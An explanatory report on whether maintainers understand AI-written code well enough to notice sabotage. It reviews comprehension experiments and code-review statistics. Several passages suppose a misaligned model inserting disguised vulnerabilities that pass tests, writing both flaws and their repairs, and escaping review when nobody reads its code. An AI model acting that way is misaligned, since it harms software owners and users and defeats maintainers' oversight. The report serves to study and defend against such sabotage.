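# Human understanding of AI-maintained code and the detection of sabotage

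## What it takes to understand a codebase, and what counts as sabotage

Software maintenance is the work of keeping a program correct and useful after its first release, which includes fixing faults, adding features and adapting it to new machines and rules. Programmers do this work on a codebase, which is all the source code used to build the software, along with the history of its changes. The people responsible for accepting changes and keeping the software working are its maintainers. Until recently, they or colleagues they could question had written most of the code. That has changed with coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase, edit files and run tests over many steps with little human input. In an AI-maintained codebase, these agents write most of the changes, including most repairs. The software may run well for years even though none of its maintainers could explain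 how it works.

This is a practical problem and possibly a security problem. Some attackers harm software by changing its source code, and a maintainer who knows the code well is one obstacle to them.

### From author to user

An author, human or agent, edits a copy of the code and submits the edit as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge it into the shared codebase. Automated tests usually run at this point. Someone other than the author then does a code review: they read the added and removed lines, ask questions, and approve or reject the change. If they approve it, a maintainer merges it. A build system turns the merged source and the third-party code it depends on into the program that users run, which the project releases under a version number.

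Review is the only step where a human routinely reads the change. Hardly anyone reads the built program, which is often machine instructions. People return to the source later when something breaks or they want to extend it, and over the years this adds up to a good deal of unplanned inspection. Where agents make the repairs, they also do much of this later reading.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard that sets out protections for each step of the software supply chain. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* lists what can go wrong at each step, from an insider submitting a harmful change to an intruder tampering with the build. Its main remedy at the review step is to require two people to review every change, and a robot account that wrote the change does not count as one of the two. This rule ensures that people approve a change, but not that they understand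 it. The working draft lists several threats as "not currently addressed", including a harmful change that looks benign to its reviewer and a reviewer who approves without reading. According to an older version of SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, a change should reflect what the software's producer intends, but an organization's intent "is difficult to define", so the standard uses approval by two authorized people as a proxy. How well their approval reflects that intent depends on how well they understood the change.

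### Naur's argument that programs live in people's heads

*Programming as Theory Building*, an essay by the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985), addresses what people would have to understand about a program. It argues that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. Naur used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which someone who has the theory of an activity can carry it out and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

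Naur's best evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Group A wrote one that worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, so group A gave them the annotated source, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. In several of the major extensions it proposed, group B still overlooked facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. It instead added patches that would have ruined the design. Members of group A saw this "instantly" and suggested simple alternatives within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

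His other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated source code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the sites running the system had the full documentation but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

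Naur concluded from these cases that documents leave out part of what programmers know about a program. A programmer with the theory can explain which part of the real world each piece of the program corresponds to and why each piece is the way it is, and can see how to fit in a new demand. Fitting it in requires noticing that it resembles something the program already does, and Naur held that nobody can write down rules for this kind of resemblance, any more than for the resemblance between faces or tunes. It follows that programmers can often make the same change in several ways that all behave correctly, but only someone with the theory can tell which of them belong in the program. Newcomers acquire the theory by working alongside people who have it. When the team that holds it breaks up, Naur calls the program "dead", even if it still runs, and he calls reviving its theory from the documentation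 alone "strictly impossible".

Group A's instant recognition that something did not fit is relevant to detecting sabotage, but the evidence is thin. Naur had two cases, from his own experience or from people who told him about theirs, and group B was honest. Its patches stood out because it had misunderstood the design. A saboteur who has studied the code may write a change that fits the design.

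The claim about revival also looks too strong today, since coding agents start from the text and still make changes that work. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) reverses Naur's conclusion, arguing that because agents retain nothing between sessions, the theory has to be kept outside them, mainly in the code, where people and machines can inspect and test it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) similarly argues that well-written natural language conveys a program's theory very effectively. Both may be right about what an agent needs to work, but a maintainer who has not read the text gains nothing from it. And if agents write the explanations as well as the code, a maintainer who learns the program from those explanations is relying on the same system whose changes need checking.

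### Cognitive debt

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) recounts that Ward Cunningham coined the debt metaphor in 1992 to describe shipping immature code quickly and doing extra work later. Technical debt makes code harder to change because of earlier shortcuts. Cognitive debt, also called comprehension debt, is the gap between what a team understands of its software and what it needs to understand to change it safely. Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) places this debt in people rather than in code. No one person has to understand everything, as long as the team together understands enough.

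A codebase can have a lot of technical debt and little comprehension debt, or the reverse. For example, an agent may write tidy, well-tested code that the team has never understood. Developers can find technical debt by looking at the code, but according to *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), comprehension debt stays invisible until somebody needs the missing understanding. Storey (2026) noted in a blog post that failing builds don't usually reveal it either.

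The terminology is still unsettled. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) finds that recent work uses "comprehension debt" for an individual's loss of understanding and "cognitive debt" for a group's. An earlier experiment on essay writing used "cognitive debt" for a decline in people's own mental engagement. The group's understanding matters most for detecting sabotage, because only one person needs to notice it.

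Heavy use of AI doesn't always produce the debt either. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that someone can delegate a great deal and keep the debt low by checking, explaining and maintaining the results, while a single opaque component can create a lot of debt if it is critical enough. The share of code that AI wrote is therefore a poor measure of how much debt a team has.

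The definition has another limitation because it measures understanding by the ability to make safe changes. A team might know enough to add a feature without breaking anything but not enough to recognize a planted weakness. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) write in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* that an analyst looking for vulnerabilities has to understand the system thoroughly, because the flaws may be anywhere in it.

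### Bugs, negligence and sabotage

Landwehr's group, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, documented 50 real security flaws and recorded, among other things, whether each had been introduced intentionally or inadvertently. Inadvertent flaws include both honest bugs and negligent changes. An honest bug is a mistake by an author who meant well and took ordinary care. A negligent change comes from an author who meant no harm but didn't take that care, for example by submitting a tool's output unchecked. Sabotage is a deliberate, concealed change, made by a person or an AI system, that harms the software or its owners. The typical example is a backdoor, which is a deliberately hidden way into a system or a hidden weakness that its author can use.

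A code change isn't sabotage just because it was deliberate. Programmers sometimes add a feature on purpose, such as one for remote debugging, that also happens to give intruders a way in. Landwehr and colleagues classify such a flaw as intentional but non-malicious, and remark that "characterizing intention is tricky".

They cared about intention because it affects which defenses are worth paying for. If most flaws are accidents, more review and testing should reduce them. If the serious ones are mostly malicious, review and testing are "much less likely to help", and an organization may do better to hire more trustworthy programmers or have testers try to break in. They expected investigators to be able to tell the two apart in practice, since hardly anyone writes a Trojan horse (a useful-looking program that secretly abuses its user's rights) by accident. That argument is convincing for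 a whole program built to do harm, but much less so for a flaw a line or two long, because a missing check looks the same whether the programmer forgot it or left it out on purpose.

The developers of the Linux operating-system kernel ran into this difficulty in 2021. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent them deliberately flawed patches under false identities to test whether reviewers would catch the flaws. In April 2021, students at the university sent more bad patches. According to Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"*, the students said these patches came from a new static analyzer, a program that looks for errors in code without running it. If so, the April patches were negligent at worst. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable version, objected that they were clearly incorrect and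 banned the whole university from contributing.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then had developers re-review 435 changes associated with the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that 349 were correct, 39 were incorrect and still needed fixing, and later changes had already fixed another 25. (The remaining 22 no longer mattered, predated the research group, or were removed at their author's request.) Ordinary review had therefore let through 64 faulty changes, about 15% of the total. Kees Cook (2021), a member of the board, conceded on the kernel's mailing list that an earlier announcement should have separated the deliberate flaws from the unintentional ones found in the re-review. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers who worked on the re-review.

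From all that reading, the developers could establish that a change was wrong, but they needed evidence from outside the code to know why it had been made. For the 2020 patches they had that evidence, because the researchers had written a paper about what they did. A real saboteur would be unlikely to provide it. The reason for a change matters because a maintainer who mistakes a planted flaw for an ordinary bug will fix it and keep accepting the author's work, while one who suspects sabotage has to re-examine everything that author has touched.

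Intention is even harder to establish when an AI wrote the code. Landwehr and colleagues did not wish "to endow programs with intentions", so they attributed the malice in malicious code to the person who put it there. When a language model writes a flaw on its own initiative, there may be no such person. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, partly avoids the problem by defining sabotage broadly. Its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* covers a model's tampering with an organization's systems or decisions in ways that raise the risk of a later catastrophe, whether inadvertently or in pursuit of dangerous goals. A company that wants to estimate total harm has good reason to include accidents, but they are less relevant to whether maintainers would notice a concealed change, because nobody is trying to hide them.

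### Who might plant a flaw

One possible saboteur is an outsider who sends useful changes until the maintainers trust them enough to let them approve other people's work. One of the two approvals that SLSA requires may then be worthless. An honest reviewer may still read the harmful change and might ask what it is for.

An attacker can also take over a tool, such as the build system, a bot account with permission to submit changes, or a coding agent. This is a form of supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or tools they already trust. If the tampering happens during the build, it doesn't appear in the source code, so even a maintainer who knows every line will find nothing wrong there.

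The last possibility is that the model itself is misaligned, pursuing aims or using means that its developers and users would reject. Anthropic's report describes models that write a large amount of critical code and use that access to insert vulnerabilities. Anthropic would consider serious harm very unlikely if models cannot reliably do complex technical tasks and people review their work closely, but "highly plausible" if models routinely do significant technical work with very little human oversight. The likelihood also depends on the models' goals and on monitoring. A human infiltrator usually has to get past colleagues who know the code, whereas in an AI-maintained codebase the same model might write the original change, the later repair and the explanation of both.

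### The worry as three claims

The concern about AI-maintained code depends on three claims, all of which have to hold:

1. When AI agents maintain a codebase, the people responsible for it understand it less.
2. People who understand a codebase less are less likely to notice sabotage in it.
3. No other check fills the gap.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) gives some direct support for the first. It describes teams that accept working code before they understand it and then hand the bugs back to AI. But teams can also use AI to explain code, and it would take experiments to measure how much understanding they lose on balance.

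The second claim is less certain than it sounds. Group A's ability to quickly spot what didn't fit supports it, as does the view of Landwehr and colleagues that finding flaws takes thorough knowledge of the system. The claim would be false if maintainers who know their code well miss planted flaws about as often as those who don't. In that case, AI maintenance would do little harm to security, because human understanding had never contributed much to it.

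Candidates for the third include AI systems that audit code, formal verification (a machine-checked proof that a program meets a precise written specification) and reproducible builds, which produce an identical program each time so that others can check that it came from the published source. These do not all work against the same saboteur. A reproducible build can expose tampering with a build server, but it will reproduce a flaw that a trusted contributor or a model has written into the source.

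## Experiments on how well developers understand code that AI wrote for them

Researchers have begun to test the first of these claims, that people understand less of their code when AI writes it. They measure program comprehension, the ability to say what code does and why, and to predict the effects of a change. Most of the experiments end with a quiz about the code. One ends with a search for errors, and it is the most relevant to sabotage because it also tests the second claim, that people who understand less of their code notice less.

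### A search for planted faults

Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig tested how well people understand code that AI wrote for them in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, published in November 2026. Their 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each participant got three small Java tasks: removing a line break from the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. They solved one task themselves, with web searches but no AI, and another with a chat assistant running on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small language model. For the remaining task, they only read the description. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, so differences in task difficulty could not explain the results. Differences in ability between groups could not explain them either, because every participant went through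 all three conditions.

Participants did not know the study was about comprehension, so they had no reason to study the code harder than usual. They read the task before learning whether they could use AI. The researchers ran their own tests on each solution and sent it back for revision if it failed.

The researchers then added seeded faults to the code by hand. These are errors put into code on purpose to see who finds them (some studies call them mutations). The faults were small edits, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one, and the code still compiled. The researchers put four faults in each participant's own two solutions and five in the program the participant had never seen, so that nobody could rely on a fixed number. Participants then had to mark the faults by reading the code, with only the task description to help them.

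| | Self-written | AI-assisted | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per fault | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The modelled times account for differences between participants, tasks and task order. The gap between self-written and AI-assisted code only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.043), while the gap between AI-assisted and unseen code is much larger and very unlikely to be due to chance. Participants took about 2.7 times as long per fault in unseen code as in their own (87.2 divided by 32.5), which is 168% longer. One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison and gives the difference as 268%.

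Having written the code helped partly because participants remembered it. They said they had spotted 59.3% of the faults they found in self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in AI-assisted code. Oertel and colleagues concede that they may have measured recall as much as comprehension. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), another experiment, also reports lower retention among students who used AI. Those students considered only 44.6% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 80.8% for students who worked without AI. Because memory fades, having written the code may help less after a year than it does within the hour.

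But understanding seems to have mattered too. Before the search, participants rated how well they understood each of their two solutions, and each extra point on the five-point scale went with about 20% less time per fault. This is some of the most direct evidence for the second claim, at least for simple faults. Many people don't notice a difference in their understanding, though. Of the 33 who gave ratings, 18 rated their understanding of the two solutions equally, 12 gave their self-written code a higher rating, and three gave the AI-assisted code a higher rating.

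### Time saved and faults missed

AI cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. Participants then spent 30 seconds longer searching for faults, so the net saving was about 9 minutes 40 seconds per participant.

Participants missed 28 of the 140 faults in AI-assisted code, compared with 16 of the 140 in self-written code. This is a 75% increase in missed faults, and the share found fell from 88.5% to 80%. Over the whole group, AI saved roughly 5 hours 40 minutes and led to 12 more missed faults, or about 28 minutes saved for each extra miss.

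For ordinary bugs, this could be a good trade if someone can later find and fix each one in less than half an hour. It would look even better in real code, which rarely has four faults in a few dozen lines. But the average is a poor guide when one of the faults might be a backdoor, because missing it could do more harm than all the saved hours are worth. A team could correctly decide to use AI after comparing the time saved with the bugs missed, and still become easier to sabotage.

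Participants mostly didn't spend the time they saved on checking the code. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done". In the screen recordings, the researchers found no obvious difference in how participants verified the two kinds of code. Participants ran the test suite in 25 cases for self-written code and in 27 for AI-assisted code.

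### Code that nobody has read

The AI-assisted participants still did a fair amount of work. They decided what to ask for, judged the answers and fitted the code into the project. A coding agent can do most of this itself. A maintainer who gives an agent a task, sees that the tests pass and merges the result knows what the code is supposed to do but has never read it. That is close to the unseen condition, in which participants had read a description and nothing else. A language model had even written the unseen code for two of the three tasks. (The third solution came from a widely used open-source library.)

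If developers miss faults in agent code they haven't read as often as in code they have never seen, they would miss 33% of them, compared with 11.5% for people who wrote the code themselves. Studies of working teams could better show how often developers leave agent code unread, but only 25% of respondents to a survey in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it.

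The comparison isn't exact. Participants in the unseen condition did eventually read the program, and it was short. A maintainer looking for a flaw in a large codebase first has to work out which file to open. But maintainers often know the surrounding system well, and they can run the code or ask an agent to explain it, which the experiment didn't allow.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used a coding agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the short extracts in the questions.

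The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a large difference by convention. This happened even though the agent showed them each edit for approval and summarized what it had done. When everyone had to extend their page without the agent, the agent users had little advantage, although they started from better code. After the researchers adjusted for that head start, the agent users did worse.

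Agent users did worse on three of the four kinds of question, most clearly on those about what the code contained and what it was for. They did no worse at predicting how the page would behave if a piece of its code changed, which is arguably the most useful skill for recognizing a harmful edit. But each student answered at most three questions of this kind, so the test could easily have missed a real loss.

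The agent also made it harder to tell who understood their work. Among chatbot users, students who had scored higher on a web-programming quiz beforehand built better pages. Agent users with low quiz scores built pages as good as those of high scorers, but understood their own pages less well. A manager who sees only working software could easily miss this difference. Students recognized that they understood less with the agent but preferred it anyway.

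### Ways of using AI that preserve understanding

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

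The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter fewer marks, though Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes it as scoring "17% lower". The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

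The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to participants without AI running into more errors and learning from fixing them. Maintainers need debugging skills to work out why a program is behaving incorrectly. But the quiz covered a library rather than the participants' own programs, so it is less direct evidence about understanding a codebase. It shows how someone might fail to learn what correct use of a library looks like, which would make incorrect use harder to recognize.

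Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
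| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the result | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Participants who had the assistant write their code and then asked it questions about the code did best, so people can let AI write code and still understand it. But only two participants worked this way. Participants also chose their own approach, and those who asked more questions may already have been keener to learn or better programmers.

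Similarly, participants in the fault-finding experiment took longer to find faults when more of their final code came from the assistant, and when they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. In the web-page experiment, students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, while those who let edits through automatically answered 62%. The first group had also done better on the quiz beforehand. Balepur and colleagues found that this group still scored lower than the average chatbot user, who had written the code by hand. Approving each edit may therefore lead to less understanding than writing the code.

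### Experiments that found little or no loss

Two smaller experiments found no clear drop in understanding. In both, participants worked on a codebase that other people had written, as most maintainers do.

Qiao, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, had graduate students add features to a web application of 3,818 lines. The first version of the paper had 18 participants, including three from a pilot study, and a later version, retitled *Faster but Not Wiser*, has 15, so sources disagree about the number. The later version reports that students using GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor, finished the first task in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 tests out of 13, compared with 4.2 without it. They scored 48% on questions about the application with Copilot and 52% without, a difference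 that could easily be chance.

Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they started using Copilot. That familiarity should have raised their later scores, and may have hidden a loss of understanding. With 15 people, the experiment could have reliably detected only a large effect. Qiao and colleagues also compared students who understood the code well while using Copilot with those who didn't. After writing code, the first group went back to look at it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the others. Checking may have improved their understanding, or stronger students may check more.

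In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) used a larger codebase, an online shop with 234 files for the part users see and 13 for the server. They asked 21 students to add user registration, some with ChatGPT and some without, and then to add a login function with no outside help. They measured understanding with a multiple-choice test and by having participants sketch how the parts of the system fit together. On a scale from 0 to 1, students who had used ChatGPT averaged 0.59 and the others averaged 0.62.

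That is a very small difference, but the experiment couldn't measure it precisely. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI of between a loss of 0.26 and a gain of 0.20. A loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found is within that range.

Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages hide differences between people. They classed eight participants as "AI-steered", meaning they relied on AI to understand the system or plan the change. These eight averaged 0.36. Ten participants formed their own understanding but relied on AI to carry out their plans, and they averaged 0.76. Three who could do everything alone averaged 0.73.

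These groups are weak evidence that relying on AI reduces understanding. The researchers sorted people partly by their comprehension results, so a low score could itself help to place someone in the AI-steered group. Three of the eight AI-steered participants had been in the group without AI, so their low scores can't have come from using ChatGPT during the experiment, though earlier habits might have played a part. There is better evidence that people can use AI to make a change and still understand the system if they work out for themselves how it fits together.

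The experiments may disagree because they asked about different code. Qiao's and Alakmeh's teams asked mainly about an existing system that no participant had written, while Oertel's and Balepur's teams asked about code that the participants had just produced. People learn a lot about code by writing it, and they lose much of that benefit when AI writes it. AI may do less to reduce their understanding of existing code if they would only have skimmed it anyway. If so, AI would do little immediate harm to a team's knowledge of its old code, but the team would understand less and less of its codebase as agents replaced that code. No experiment has followed a team long enough to test this.

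A larger study found that people understood their code slightly less well when they used AI. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) gave 69 people, including 14 professional developers, two coding tasks each, one with AI tools and one without. The median participant completed 84% of the task with AI and 35% without it. When asked afterwards about their own code, the median participant answered 87.5% of questions correctly with AI and 100% without. They could look at the code as they answered, so the lower score wasn't only a failure of memory. They may have scored lower with AI simply because they had completed more of the task and had more code to explain.

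*How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, a summary in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, reports that the loss of comprehension was statistically significant only on open questions, such as why the participant had chosen a particular approach. On questions about where the code did something, the difference could have been due to chance. Naur thought a program's text could not fully convey the reasons behind it, so a maintainer who has lost those reasons may not easily recover them by reading the code.

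### Whether other people can work with the code

An author's loss of understanding would matter less if other developers could easily take over the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting programs to other participants, who had to extend them without AI.

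The new developers took about as long with AI-assisted code as with code written by hand, and the quality of their work didn't differ significantly. The researchers measured quality partly with an automated score that penalizes patterns known to make code hard to follow. Their analysis suggested that any benefit from the original author's use of AI was small and very uncertain. The original authors' median completion time was 30.7% lower with AI.

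The experiment that Borg and colleagues ran in late 2024 is good evidence that AI-assisted code was not inherently harder to work with, at least at that time. It had more professional participants than any of the comprehension experiments, and the developers worked on a realistic task. It also undermines the idea that people understand AI-assisted code less because the code itself is obscure.

This experiment doesn't show that losing the author's understanding is harmless. All the developers in the second phase were new to the code they received, so none of them had an author's knowledge to lose. The fault-finding experiment suggests that this knowledge helps a lot, since participants missed far fewer faults in code they had written than in code they had never seen. Normally, at least one person on a team knows each part of its software this well. If an agent writes a part and nobody studies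 it, the team may have no such person, however readable the code is. The second phase also tested only whether developers could add a feature, not whether they would notice a hidden flaw.

### From small experiments to real sabotage

All of these experiments used small tasks and tested people within hours of their work. Some participants in the fault-finding experiment expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the program. That is plausible, since catching up on a million lines of code is much harder than reading a single method. But developers of large systems also forget what they wrote and never see most of what their colleagues write, so a realistic baseline would be lower than the 88.5% that participants achieved on code they had just written.

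The AI systems were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Apart from Balepur's team, the researchers mostly studied chat assistants and tools that suggest code. Oertel and colleagues note that better models could either improve or reduce understanding. People have less reason to look at code that is right the first time, but such code may also be closer to what they expect and therefore easier to follow. Shen and Tamkin think agents probably cause a greater loss of knowledge than chat assistants, because users no longer have to think through each question they ask.

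Participants in the fault-finding experiment must have found more faults because they knew that someone had put errors into the code. The code was also short, and looking for errors was their only job. A maintainer reading a pull request usually expects it to be honest and has other things to do, so detection rates in ordinary work are likely to be lower for all three kinds of code. Studies of code reviewers give a better idea of how much lower.

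Finally, nobody had tried to disguise the faults. They made the program do something visibly different from its description, and good tests would have caught many of them. A saboteur would choose a change that passes the tests and looks reasonable to a reader. An author's memory of the code might not help much against that, since a change can be harmful without contradicting anything the author remembers. Or it might help more than it does with undisguised faults, if only someone who knows why the code is the way it is would find the change odd. None of these experiments used disguised flaws, so they don't show which is true.

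## How working teams lose track of code written by agents

No experiment has followed a team as its codebase grows, so most of the evidence about the longer term comes from developers' own accounts. Public repositories provide some measurements of how often people review agents' changes, but not of how well people understand those changes.

### A student team that got stuck

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, wrote in February 2026 about seeing this problem while teaching an entrepreneurship course. Student teams were building software products over a semester and shipping features quickly. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed technical debt, meaning messy code and hurried design. But when Storey questioned them, nobody on the team could explain why they had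 made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together.

This is one teacher's observation of one team, with no similar team working without AI for comparison. Storey's fuller article on the case doesn't say how much of the code AI had written.

That article adds intent debt to technical and cognitive debt. Intent debt is a lack of written goals, constraints and reasons, which occurs when documents, specifications and tests are missing or out of date. The student team also had intent debt, because it had never written down why it made its decisions.

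Each debt tends to increase the others. Newcomers can't form an accurate picture of a system whose purpose nobody recorded. People who misunderstand a system make poor changes to it, which make it harder to understand. Storey thinks AI may reduce technical debt, by tidying code and generating tests, while the other two debts grow. If so, a codebase could score better on the usual measures of quality while its maintainers understood it less.

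Intent debt also matters for detecting sabotage, although Storey was writing about keeping software healthy rather than secure. A reviewer who finds an odd change needs to know what the code was for to judge whether the change belongs there. If nobody wrote that down and nobody remembers, it is easy to approve the change anyway.

### More code than people can read

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* gives the most detailed account from industry. It draws on interviews with 20 people at 12 organizations, held between February and May 2026, and a later survey of 80 practitioners. All of them build AI agents for software work. Of the 20 interviewees, 18 also used such agents in their own daily work, and 15 worked for large technology companies. They are early adopters, so their experience may show where other teams are heading, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is now.

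Sixteen interviewees said agents had sped up their programming, and none reported a slowdown. One had not written a line by hand in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000. Another said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000. "There is really no way to read it," this person said, and colleagues had started to give up. At one organization, AI-generated code grew from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, 45 times the earlier rate.

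The code was also hard to follow. Interviewees described agents adding conditions to long functions instead of reorganizing them, and leaving old versions of code beside the new ones. One interviewee found the same thousand lines in two places, along with a function that nothing used. A reader has to rule out this kind of clutter before deciding whether any of the code is suspicious.

Teams merged such code because it worked. Some did so knowing that it would cause problems later. One interviewee said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," but felt they had to keep going. The study uses the term "comprehension debt" for understanding that teams knowingly put off.

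*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, which Storey co-wrote and which was published in October 2026, describes a debt that people are less aware of. It reviews 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, mostly blog posts and articles by practitioners. These were selected from 135 candidates by excluding any that were off topic or scored below 5 out of 10 for quality. In many of these accounts, passing tests hide the debt until someone has to change the code or deal with a failure. One writer describes a ten-minute fix that became a "four-hour forensic investigation" because no one understood the system. Both descriptions can be true of the same team, since a developer may know that they skipped over a change without knowing what they missed in it.

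The writers blame the speed of generation, deadline pressure, and polished code that makes reviewers less careful. They also report that developers who don't know their system well enough can't do effective threat modeling, or working out how an attacker might harm it.

The review gives no counts, because people who blog about AI are not a representative sample. The 76 sources are also not fully independent, because many of the writers were responding to Storey's post. Publication peaked in March 2026, the month after that post made the term popular. The researchers excluded posts that only restated it.

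Surveys provide numbers, but these are still self-reports. Of the 116 Bangladeshi developers surveyed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. This had happened to them at least once, perhaps in trivial code. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that the main bottleneck has moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. A research firm ran that survey for Undo, which sells tools for finding the causes of software failures and so has a commercial interest in the result.

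### Agents that repair agents' code

When unread code fails, its maintainers have to either learn how it works or find someone else to fix it. One interviewee's team asks an AI to analyze and fix the bug, then runs regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. If the tests pass, the team merges the fix without understanding that either. The next failure is harder for a person to diagnose, so the team has more reason to use the agent again.

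Only 53.9% of survey respondents rated this practice effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices in the study. According to the study, it works around the debt instead of reducing it, and makes the team more dependent on AI.

It also removes a chance to learn. Developers who fixed their own errors in Shen and Tamkin's experiment seem to have learned from doing so, and a maintainer who traces a failure through a system usually learns more about that system. The review of practitioners' accounts suggests that giving up on understanding may be a result of cognitive debt as well as a cause, but nobody has yet tested whether each makes the other worse in teams.

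This arrangement depends heavily on the tests. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was good, and some pointed out that existing tests can be incomplete or out of date. Sabotage is a further problem because a team calls an agent to repair something when it visibly breaks, and a backdoor may leave everything working. Agents could then fix bugs for years without anyone having a reason to look at the planted flaw.

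One interviewee would go further and stop maintaining the code altogether. The team would keep the specifications and tests, and have agents regenerate the program when it needed a new version. In the survey, 67.1% of respondents rated this approach effective. It might remove a flaw planted in the old code, but people would understand the replacement no better than the old code, and a misaligned model would have another chance to plant a new one.

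### How often agents' changes go unreviewed

Records from GitHub, where many projects store code and review changes, provide a check on these accounts. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and people visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

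Human-written changes, like those by agents, often get little attention. In repositories that had both kinds, people took part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those by humans. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human ones, so some people were directing the work rather than evaluating it.

These figures include pull requests that nobody merged, and they count a bare "looks good to me" as human review. They exclude anyone who read a change without commenting.

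*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked only merged changes over time. The share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. This is good evidence that open-source projects are not merging a growing share of agents' code unseen.

It is less clear that the reviews were independent. In 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had asked for it. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether that developer is counted as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work. For detecting sabotage, the right way to count depends on whether the suspect is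 the model or the developer. A developer who carefully reads an agent's change is a check on a misaligned model, but not on their own attempt to plant something. Under SLSA's two-person rule, this developer would be only one of the two people required.

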